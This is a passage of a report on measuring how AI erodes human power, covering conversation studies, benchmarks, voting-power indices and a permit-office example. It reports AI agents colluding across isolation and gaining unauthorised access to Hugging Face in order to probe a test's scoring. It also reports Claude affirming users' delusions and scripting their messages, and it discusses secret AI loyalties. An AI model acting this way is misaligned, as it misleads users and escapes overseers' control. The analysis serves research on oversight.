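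The study uses a narrower idea than power. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of its examples, a resident who cares about a forest has no time to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI system to write for her. If the letter misstates her position, she has been situationally disempowered, even though she can still send another.

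Sharma and colleagues say they are concerned with outcomes, not capacities. By their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device has lost nothing important. Their results are therefore evidence about whether people acted on their own values, and only indirect evidence about "power to".

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe cases might include Claude confirming a delusion or a user handing over decisions in many parts of her life. The study separately counted cases with signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret.

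| What the raters found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 1 in 300 |

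Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. If moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development made up around 40 per cent of all use.

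In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with people who thought that spies or relatives were persecuting them. In others, it wrote people's messages to partners word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Such small percentages are sensitive to rating mistakes. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of the human one, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "severe" would count as agreement. If the AI wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 5,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, that would produce 300 false cases, about a quarter of the total. The study also missed some real cases. An initial filter removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. People who regret following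 advice often don't go back and tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users did not know they were false. Users gave lower ratings than average to conversations with signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their values.

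These ratings matter because developers use human approval to train AI systems, as in Oberman's model. But his model assumes that a person's approval rises as she comes to rely on the adviser. The ratings don't show whether it does, because they compare different conversations rather than following the same person over time. Anthropic's training also doesn't necessarily reward what users liked here. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of program used to score Claude's replies in training, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the program scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

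In the rated conversations, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude may have changed, different people may have chosen to leave ratings, or they may have become more willing to talk about personal problems. The study couldn't separate these causes.

The study examined each conversation separately, so it also can't show whether anyone's abilities declined. A man who asks for help with one difficult message and writes the next one himself looks the same in the data as a man who never writes his own messages again. The study doesn't show what people would have done without Claude either, and some might have followed a domineering friend or a horoscope. It also omits the people who received the messages, whom Yang and colleagues would call bystanders.

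### Testing how assistants reply

Another way to check is to test the AI systems directly. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) sent 3,000 invented requests to each of 25 AI models and scored the replies on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment, which is close to "power to".

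| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information before giving an answer | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual values without steering her towards ordinary ones | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement that the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
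| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, the user's girlfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No company's models did best on every behaviour. Anthropic's had the highest average for leaving important decisions to the user, at 59.5 per cent, and xAI's had the lowest, at 17.8 per cent. But Anthropic's were the worst at accepting unusual values, at 25.1 per cent. One reason may be that some of these behaviours require a model to do as the user says and others require it to resist the user.

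Several of the newest models asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones. But on social boundaries, the scores of Anthropic's models fell from around 90 per cent for Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent for Claude 4. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't automatically bring support for agency.

An AI model graded the replies, and 468 people checked some of its work. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. So the model did fairly well, but people disagree a good deal about which replies support agency. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to decide on a job offer for her because she has thought about it for weeks and can't bear to think about it any more. If the chatbot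 refused, she might not feel that this had increased her power.

The test covers only one reply to each request and measures what models write, not what happens to people afterwards. Its examples of unusual values are rather artificial, such as a user who cares a great deal about palindromes. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025 and have since been replaced.

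A later test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), points to similar problems. Models scored relatively low on measures of user agency and thinking, especially because they did planning that the user might have been better off doing herself. The pass rate on one measure of this was zero, though the scoring needs further checks before anyone can attribute all of the failures to the models. The test also left out products with special modes for students or children.

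### Power handed over and power taken

In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorted judgements or actions, users asked for a verdict or a script and seldom objected to what they got. These users handed power over, whereas the worry about AI power-seeking is mostly about systems that take it. In 2026 AI companies provided an example of each.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work and gave Claude its role in it. The company's own models produced the ratings behind the figure, so it would be worth having outsiders repeat them.

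Even if the figure is right, we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's researchers lost power. Suppose people used to lead all 100 of the company's projects. If it now runs 150 and Claude leads 26 per cent of them, Claude leads 39 and people lead 111, more than before. If the total is still 100, people lead only 74. Either way, a junior researcher who would have led her first project this year might be worse off, while her manager gets more done.

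The company could presumably take this power back by giving the projects to people again. That would become harder if its researchers fell out of practice, or if rivals who kept using AI pulled ahead. Supervision helps only if the supervisors understand the work well enough to reject it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that a person can keep the final choice about whether to use what an AI assistant produced without controlling the action it carries out. A planning officer who signs forty of the system's letters in a morning has the final say over each, but probably has little control over what they do.

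The other example is a break-in reported in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. AI agents run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities in July. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scoring them.

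Nobody had given the agents this access, and they seem to have sought it as a means to something else, which fits Carlsmith's account of power-seeking. Hugging Face lost control over who could enter its systems. OpenAI lost the ability to keep its agents inside the test, and by its own account it did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The companies could stop the agents and close off the access, but if an intruder has learned or copied something, nobody can make sure that every copy is gone.

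A single incident proves that this can happen, but not how often. People investigated this one because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and others may have gone unnoticed. The agents were also taking a test that called for hacking, so their behaviour may not be typical of AI systems doing ordinary office work.

Power handed over by agreement can be harder to recover than power taken by force. The victim of a break-in wants the access closed. When an organisation agrees to hand over power, there may be no one looking for a loss, and the people who could reverse the decision may leave or forget how to do the work.

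The council could find out how much power it has lost by switching the permit system off for two weeks each year and having the remaining staff handle applications. Suppose the office decided 20 applications a day before it had the system and manages 6 during the trial. The council would then know that leaving its supplier would cause a long backlog, and it could hire and train planners before the contract came up for renewal. It should also ask the neighbours whether anyone still phones them before a wall is built.

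## Choosing a measure of risk

After these checks, councillors will want to turn the findings into a figure they can compare from year to year. They should choose it carefully, because some measures of power always show one party's gain as another's loss, whatever actually happened.

The study of voting power shows this most clearly. When a committee votes under fixed rules, anyone can calculate how much each member can affect the result.

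### Shares of power and chances of deciding

The number of votes a member has is a poor guide to its power. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives the example of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972. In its Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had no power, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes with about a two-hundredth of its population. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never bring a total up to 12. Someone who measured an AI system's power by its budget, or by the number of accounts it can open, could similarly overestimate or underestimate it.

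In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a better measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that the members declare their support for a motion one at a time, in random order. A member's *Shapley-Shubik index* is its chance of being the one who brings the total up to the number of votes needed. Every order has exactly one such member, so the indices always add up to 1. If one member's index rises by 0.1, the others' must fall by a total of 0.1. Power in this sense is zero-sum by definition, so no observation of a real committee could show otherwise.

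The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had taken a different approach in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The *absolute Banzhaf measure* is the chance that a member's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Belgium could change the result in 6 of the 32 ways the other five countries could vote, so its measure was 3/16. France's was 5/16 and Luxembourg's was 0, although Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time if everyone had tossed coins. The measures don't have to add up to a fixed total, so every member's can rise or fall together.

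Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, describe a way to price this kind of power. Suppose you will gain a million pounds if a committee passes a motion and lose a million if it doesn't, and you have no idea how anyone will vote. A member whose measure of power is 1/4 offers to sell you her vote. Buying it improves your expected result by £250,000, so it is worth paying any price below that.

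Many later researchers divided each member's Banzhaf measure by the total for all members to get a share. In *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover admit that they, like most others, had once treated this share as part of some fixed quantity. The mistake matters when the rules change. After Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, Ireland's share of voting power rose, but its absolute power fell, as did that of all nine other existing members. Ireland's share rose only because most of the others lost more.

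Felsenthal and Machover trace the confusion to two different ideas of what voters want. A share makes sense if the winners divide a fixed prize, while the absolute measure makes sense if voters care about whether the motion passes. The sociologist James Coleman had objected in 1971 that committees are seldom engaged in "a division of the spoils among the winners". They are usually deciding whether to do something, and the result affects everybody. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention where the delegations that back the winning candidate can expect rewards.

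Shares therefore suit the question of who gets the water from a valley's only river better than whether a town can build a flood wall. Even for prizes, Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the Shapley-Shubik index is sound. The index remains popular, and *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of power measures, calls it a key tool for analysing who controls companies. But Felsenthal and Machover cite a study of large companies with a few big shareholders and very many tiny ones, in which the Banzhaf index came much closer to experts' judgements of the big shareholders' real power.

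Coleman also wanted to measure what a group can do as a whole. His *power of a collectivity to act* is the fraction of all possible vote patterns that pass a motion. The six countries of the Community could vote in 64 ways, 14 of which passed a motion, so the Council's power to act was about 22 per cent. An earlier version of this work, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it from the start, and that adding members weakened it further. This measure is close to Parsons's idea of collective power, and it can rise or fall.

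### Three boards

Suppose three people run a housing trust and are considering giving an AI system a seat on their board. The figures in this invented example were calculated for this report from the definitions above and can be checked by hand.

On Board A, the three people have one vote each and all must agree. On Board B, an AI system joins with two votes, and a motion needs three of the five. On Board C, the AI has three votes and a motion needs four of the six.

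| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's absolute power | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| AI's absolute power | – | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Each person's Shapley-Shubik share | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| AI's Shapley-Shubik share | – | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Board's power to act | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Can the people pass a motion without the AI? | Yes, if united | Yes, if united | No |

For any one person on Board B, the other three members can vote in eight ways. The person's vote decides the result only when the others' yes votes add up to exactly two, which happens when the AI votes yes and both other people vote no, or the reverse. So each person's vote is decisive in two of the eight cases. The whole board can vote in 16 ways. A motion passes in the seven where the AI and at least one person vote yes, and in the one where all three people vote yes and the AI votes no.

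Now suppose the trust moves from Board A to Board B. It would be correct for the company that sells the AI to say that the board's power to act has quadrupled, for a critic to say that each person's share of power has halved, and for a consultant who uses the absolute measure to say that nobody's power has changed.

The consultant's figure combines two kinds of power that Coleman separated, the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. On Board A, each person could have stopped every motion that passed, but could have rescued only one in seven of those that failed. On Board B, both proportions are one in four. Each person has given up a veto and become better able to get motions passed, and the combined figure doesn't show this trade. A member who joined the board to stop the trust from selling its land would call it a loss, whatever the combined figure.

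The board could also have gained its new speed without the AI. If the three people had dropped the unanimity rule and decided by majority, the board's power to act would also have been 1/2, and each person's absolute power would have been 1/2 instead of 1/4. On the absolute measure, each person on Board B therefore has as much power as on Board A, but only half as much as they would have in a majority vote among the three.

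All the people's figures get worse between Board B and Board C, but the most important change is in the last row. On Board B, three people who agree win every vote, and the AI becomes as powerless as Luxembourg. On Board C, they can block proposals but need the AI's consent to pass any. Adding up their individual scores would not reveal this. Felsenthal and Machover warn that a bloc's voting power is not the sum of its members' powers. The individual measures for France, Germany and Belgium added up to 13/16, but if the three had always voted together, their bloc's measure would have been 3/4. The people's scores add up to 3/4 on Board B, where their power as a bloc is 1, and to 3/8 on Board C, where it is 1/2.

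### Losses that each measure leaves out

Suppose the AI held every vote on the board but always voted as most of the three people wished. Each person would then decide the result whenever the other two disagreed, which is half the time. Measured by what they can bring about, the people would have more power than on any of the three boards, but only for as long as the AI kept voting this way. An absolute measure that takes the AI's helpful behaviour for granted therefore leaves out domination.

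The council could avoid this by measuring only the power that the rules give people, as Banzhaf did. Each person would then have zero power on a board where the AI held every vote. But this measure has the opposite weakness. Suppose the AI has no vote on Board A but writes its briefing papers, and after a year all three people follow its recommendations without reading further. Each person's absolute power is still 1/4, because the calculation assumes that people vote independently. Felsenthal and Machover liken the power people have under the rules to equality before the law, which doesn't ensure that people achieve equal things. Coleman likewise thought that analysing the rules could help predict behaviour but was not enough by itself.

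Tracking shares of power can cause alarm when nobody has been harmed. Felsenthal and Machover describe a committee of four where a motion needs three yes votes but one member has no vote. The other three each have an absolute power of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the fourth member gets a vote and three yes votes are still needed, the original members' absolute power rises to 3/8 while their shares fall to 1/4. If the fourth member were an AI system, a regulator who tracked shares would record a loss of human power, although each person's vote would decide the outcome more often. Each person would also have lost a veto, but the fall in share does not measure that loss.

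Shares can also stay level while everyone loses power. If three people switch from majority voting to unanimity, each goes from 1/2 to 1/4 on the absolute measure but still has a third of the total. Something similar could happen in a city where AI tools let anyone produce a 200-page objection to any building. Residents, builders and officials might all find it harder to get anything decided, without anyone's share changing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues more generally that people can lose control through disruption, without any AI system gaining it.

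The power to act does not measure who controls the group. It is three and a half times as high on Board C as on Board A, even though nothing passes on Board C without the AI. If the AI held every vote, the power to act would be 1/2, the same as on Board B, where three people who agree can always overrule the AI.

A total for all of humanity has a different gap, because it can rise even when one person takes power from others. Suppose that Marta, one of the three people on Board B, secretly arranges for the AI to vote as she does. She now controls three of the five votes and wins every time, so the other two people have no power. Yet the people's total absolute power has risen from 3/4 to 1, and they now have all the power on the board because the AI no longer decides anything for itself. Someone worried only about AI systems taking power from humanity would see no problem.

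### A few people with many AI systems

Much writing about AI risk treats humanity as a single party. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, for instance, discusses whether AI systems with long-term goals might try to disempower humanity. This framing is reasonable for a takeover in which every person loses, but it is a poor way to describe what Marta did.

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, considers her arrangement on the scale of a country. At present, very large projects need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. The organisers have to persuade those people that the project is at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, a small group would no longer have to persuade anyone.

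The same reasoning applies to force. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but military AI systems might obey whoever controlled them. Hadshar describes three ways a small group could get that control. A government might train the systems to be loyal to its leader instead of the law, a developer might build in a secret loyalty to itself, or someone with much better AI might hack them. A group could also become rich enough to bypass governments, or control the information everyone else relies on. She thinks these routes would reinforce each other, since money buys influence and confused voters make it easier to gain both.

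Hadshar presents this as a serious but very uncertain possibility. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and the people who are powerful now will fight to keep their power. If several companies keep competing, ordinary customers may have AI nearly as good as anyone's, which could make people's abilities more equal. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether one developer gets far ahead. It seems stronger as a reason to check who controls AI systems than as a forecast.

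An absolute measure might not show that power had become concentrated, because most people could keep what they had while their share of the total shrank, as workers do in Restrepo's model. Detecting concentration therefore requires a measure of distribution. Hadshar uses shares to describe the present, in which no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

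### What developers and governments measure now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, Marta's board has not lost control of its AI, because Marta controls it. The city has not lost control of its permit system either, as long as the council or the supplier can still change it without extreme cost.

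*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this narrow definition because emergency planners need to separate catastrophes from lesser problems, and it builds its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes cases where people passively give up control as well as cases where AI systems undermine it, provided there is no clear path to regaining it. To assess the risk, researchers look at whether AI systems can undermine control and how often they do so. According to the *Consensus*, existing evidence shows some of the abilities involved but does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

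AI developers set out their own tests in *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that list the dangers they check for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares twelve developers' frameworks. Only xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control under that name, though several others cover something close to it. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework (in February 2026), and a newer version of Meta's now covers loss of control, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. The table draws on both surveys.

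| Developer | What it examines under loss of control, or the nearest heading |
|---|---|
| Meta | Failures in people's ability to understand and oversee AI systems, including whether a system can tell when someone is testing or monitoring it |
| Google DeepMind | Misaligned models that might undermine human control |
| xAI | Tendencies that might make loss of control worse, such as deception and flattery |
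| Naver | A model's capabilities, whenever its performance improves greatly |
| OpenAI | The ability of AI to improve itself |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research |
| Magic | The ability to copy itself and adapt without help |

Nearly all of these entries concern what an AI system can do or tends to do. People appear in them only as overseers, so the human power at stake is power over the AI. This is close to Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance. None of the entries measures whether workers, voters or permit applicants can do as much as before. The closest thing elsewhere in the frameworks is a check for manipulation, which Google, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 include.

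A threshold for dangerous capabilities reflects the argument from caution, that some abilities would be hard to contain if a system misused them. It doesn't imply that every new ability takes something from people, so it would be unfair to conclude that developers think power is zero-sum. Developers can also test a model's abilities before they release it, but a city has to check for itself whether its planning office will stop phoning the neighbours.

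The *Report* also finds that frameworks seldom set explicit numerical limits on risk, though the aviation and nuclear industries do, and that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Without a limit set beforehand, a developer can more easily decide that a worrying result is acceptable.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method from safety engineering that partly addresses this problem. Analysts list the outcomes they would regard as unacceptable before they analyse what could go wrong. The paper lists six, including losses of intellectual property, reputation and revenue. The last is the loss of human agency or control over the company's own infrastructure or code. Writing the list first is good practice, but the stakeholders in this analysis are AI developers and company executives, so the losses are theirs.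 If a supplier used such a list for the permit system, it could report no losses for the year even if the neighbours had lost their influence over permit decisions.

### Building a measure for the permit office

The council should therefore begin by writing down whose power it wants to protect, and over what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends something similar, because one group can be in control while another has lost it, and a person can lose control of details but keep control of what matters more to her. "The city" is too broad an answer, as "humanity" was on Marta's board. For the permit office, the list might include applicants who want a decision, neighbours who want to object, and a council that wants to change what gets built.

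The council needs an absolute measure of what each of them can do. It could record how long applicants wait, how many objections someone reads before building starts, and how quickly a new council policy changes the system's decisions. A share is useful only where the total is fixed, as when the officer and the system disagree about an application. In those cases, the council could count how often the officer prevails.

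Absolute measures would still miss domination by a helpful system, so the council should also test whether people can overrule the system and whether they could do without it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* breaks control down into steps. To stay in control, people must be able to set and change their goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do about it, and intervene forcefully enough to make a difference. An officer with a button that reverses any refusal has little control if she never sees the refusals. To test this, the office could add twenty made-up applications with plainly wrong refusals to a month's work, then count how many refusals the staff notice and reverse within a month. The two-week trial without the system would show whether the city could stop using it.

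The council then needs to know how the power is distributed. An average can hide this, because a thousand satisfied applicants can outweigh twenty neighbours who have lost all the power they had. The council could look at the group that has lost most, and check how few people could change the system's rules without anyone else's agreement. Heitzig and Potham's combined score P gives extra weight to people with little power, but a council would find it hard to calculate and harder to explain.

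Finally, the council should decide what counts as a loss before it sees the results. Otherwise the supplier, the critic and the consultant can each pick the figure that suits them, as they could when the trust moved from Board A to Board B. The table uses invented figures and limits to show how the permit system's first year might look.

| Whose power, and over what | Before | After a year | Counts as a loss |
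|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants: wait for a decision | 4 months | 10 days | Over 4 months |
| Applicants: wrong refusals that staff reverse within a month | 12 in 20 | 5 in 20 | Under 10 in 20 |
| Neighbours: objections that someone reads before building starts | 70% | 30% | Under 60% |
| Council: time for a new policy to change decisions | 6 months | 1 month | Over 6 months |
| Council: applications its staff can decide in a day without the system | 20 | 6 | Under 12 |
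| Council: fewest people who can change the rules by themselves | 5 of 9 councillors | 1 engineer at the supplier | Anyone short of a council majority |

In this example, applicants have gained speed but lost protection against mistakes, while neighbours have lost and gained nothing. The council can steer the system more quickly than it could steer its old planning office, but it can no longer manage without the system. An engineer it has never met could also undo its policy in an afternoon.

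To combine the six rows into one number, somebody would have to decide how many days of faster permits make up for one wrong refusal that nobody reverses. That would be a political decision, even if it looked like a calculation, because the people who get the faster permits are mostly not the people who get the wrong refusals. Councillors can make that decision openly with all six rows in front of them, though the mayor may complain that six rows are harder to explain than one number.

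The rows also help the council decide what to fix. It could deal with the engineer this month by requiring council approval for any change to the rules. Writing to the neighbours before each decision would add a little time to each permit. Restoring the staff's ability to work without the system would take years, because the city would have to train new planners, so the council should start with that.
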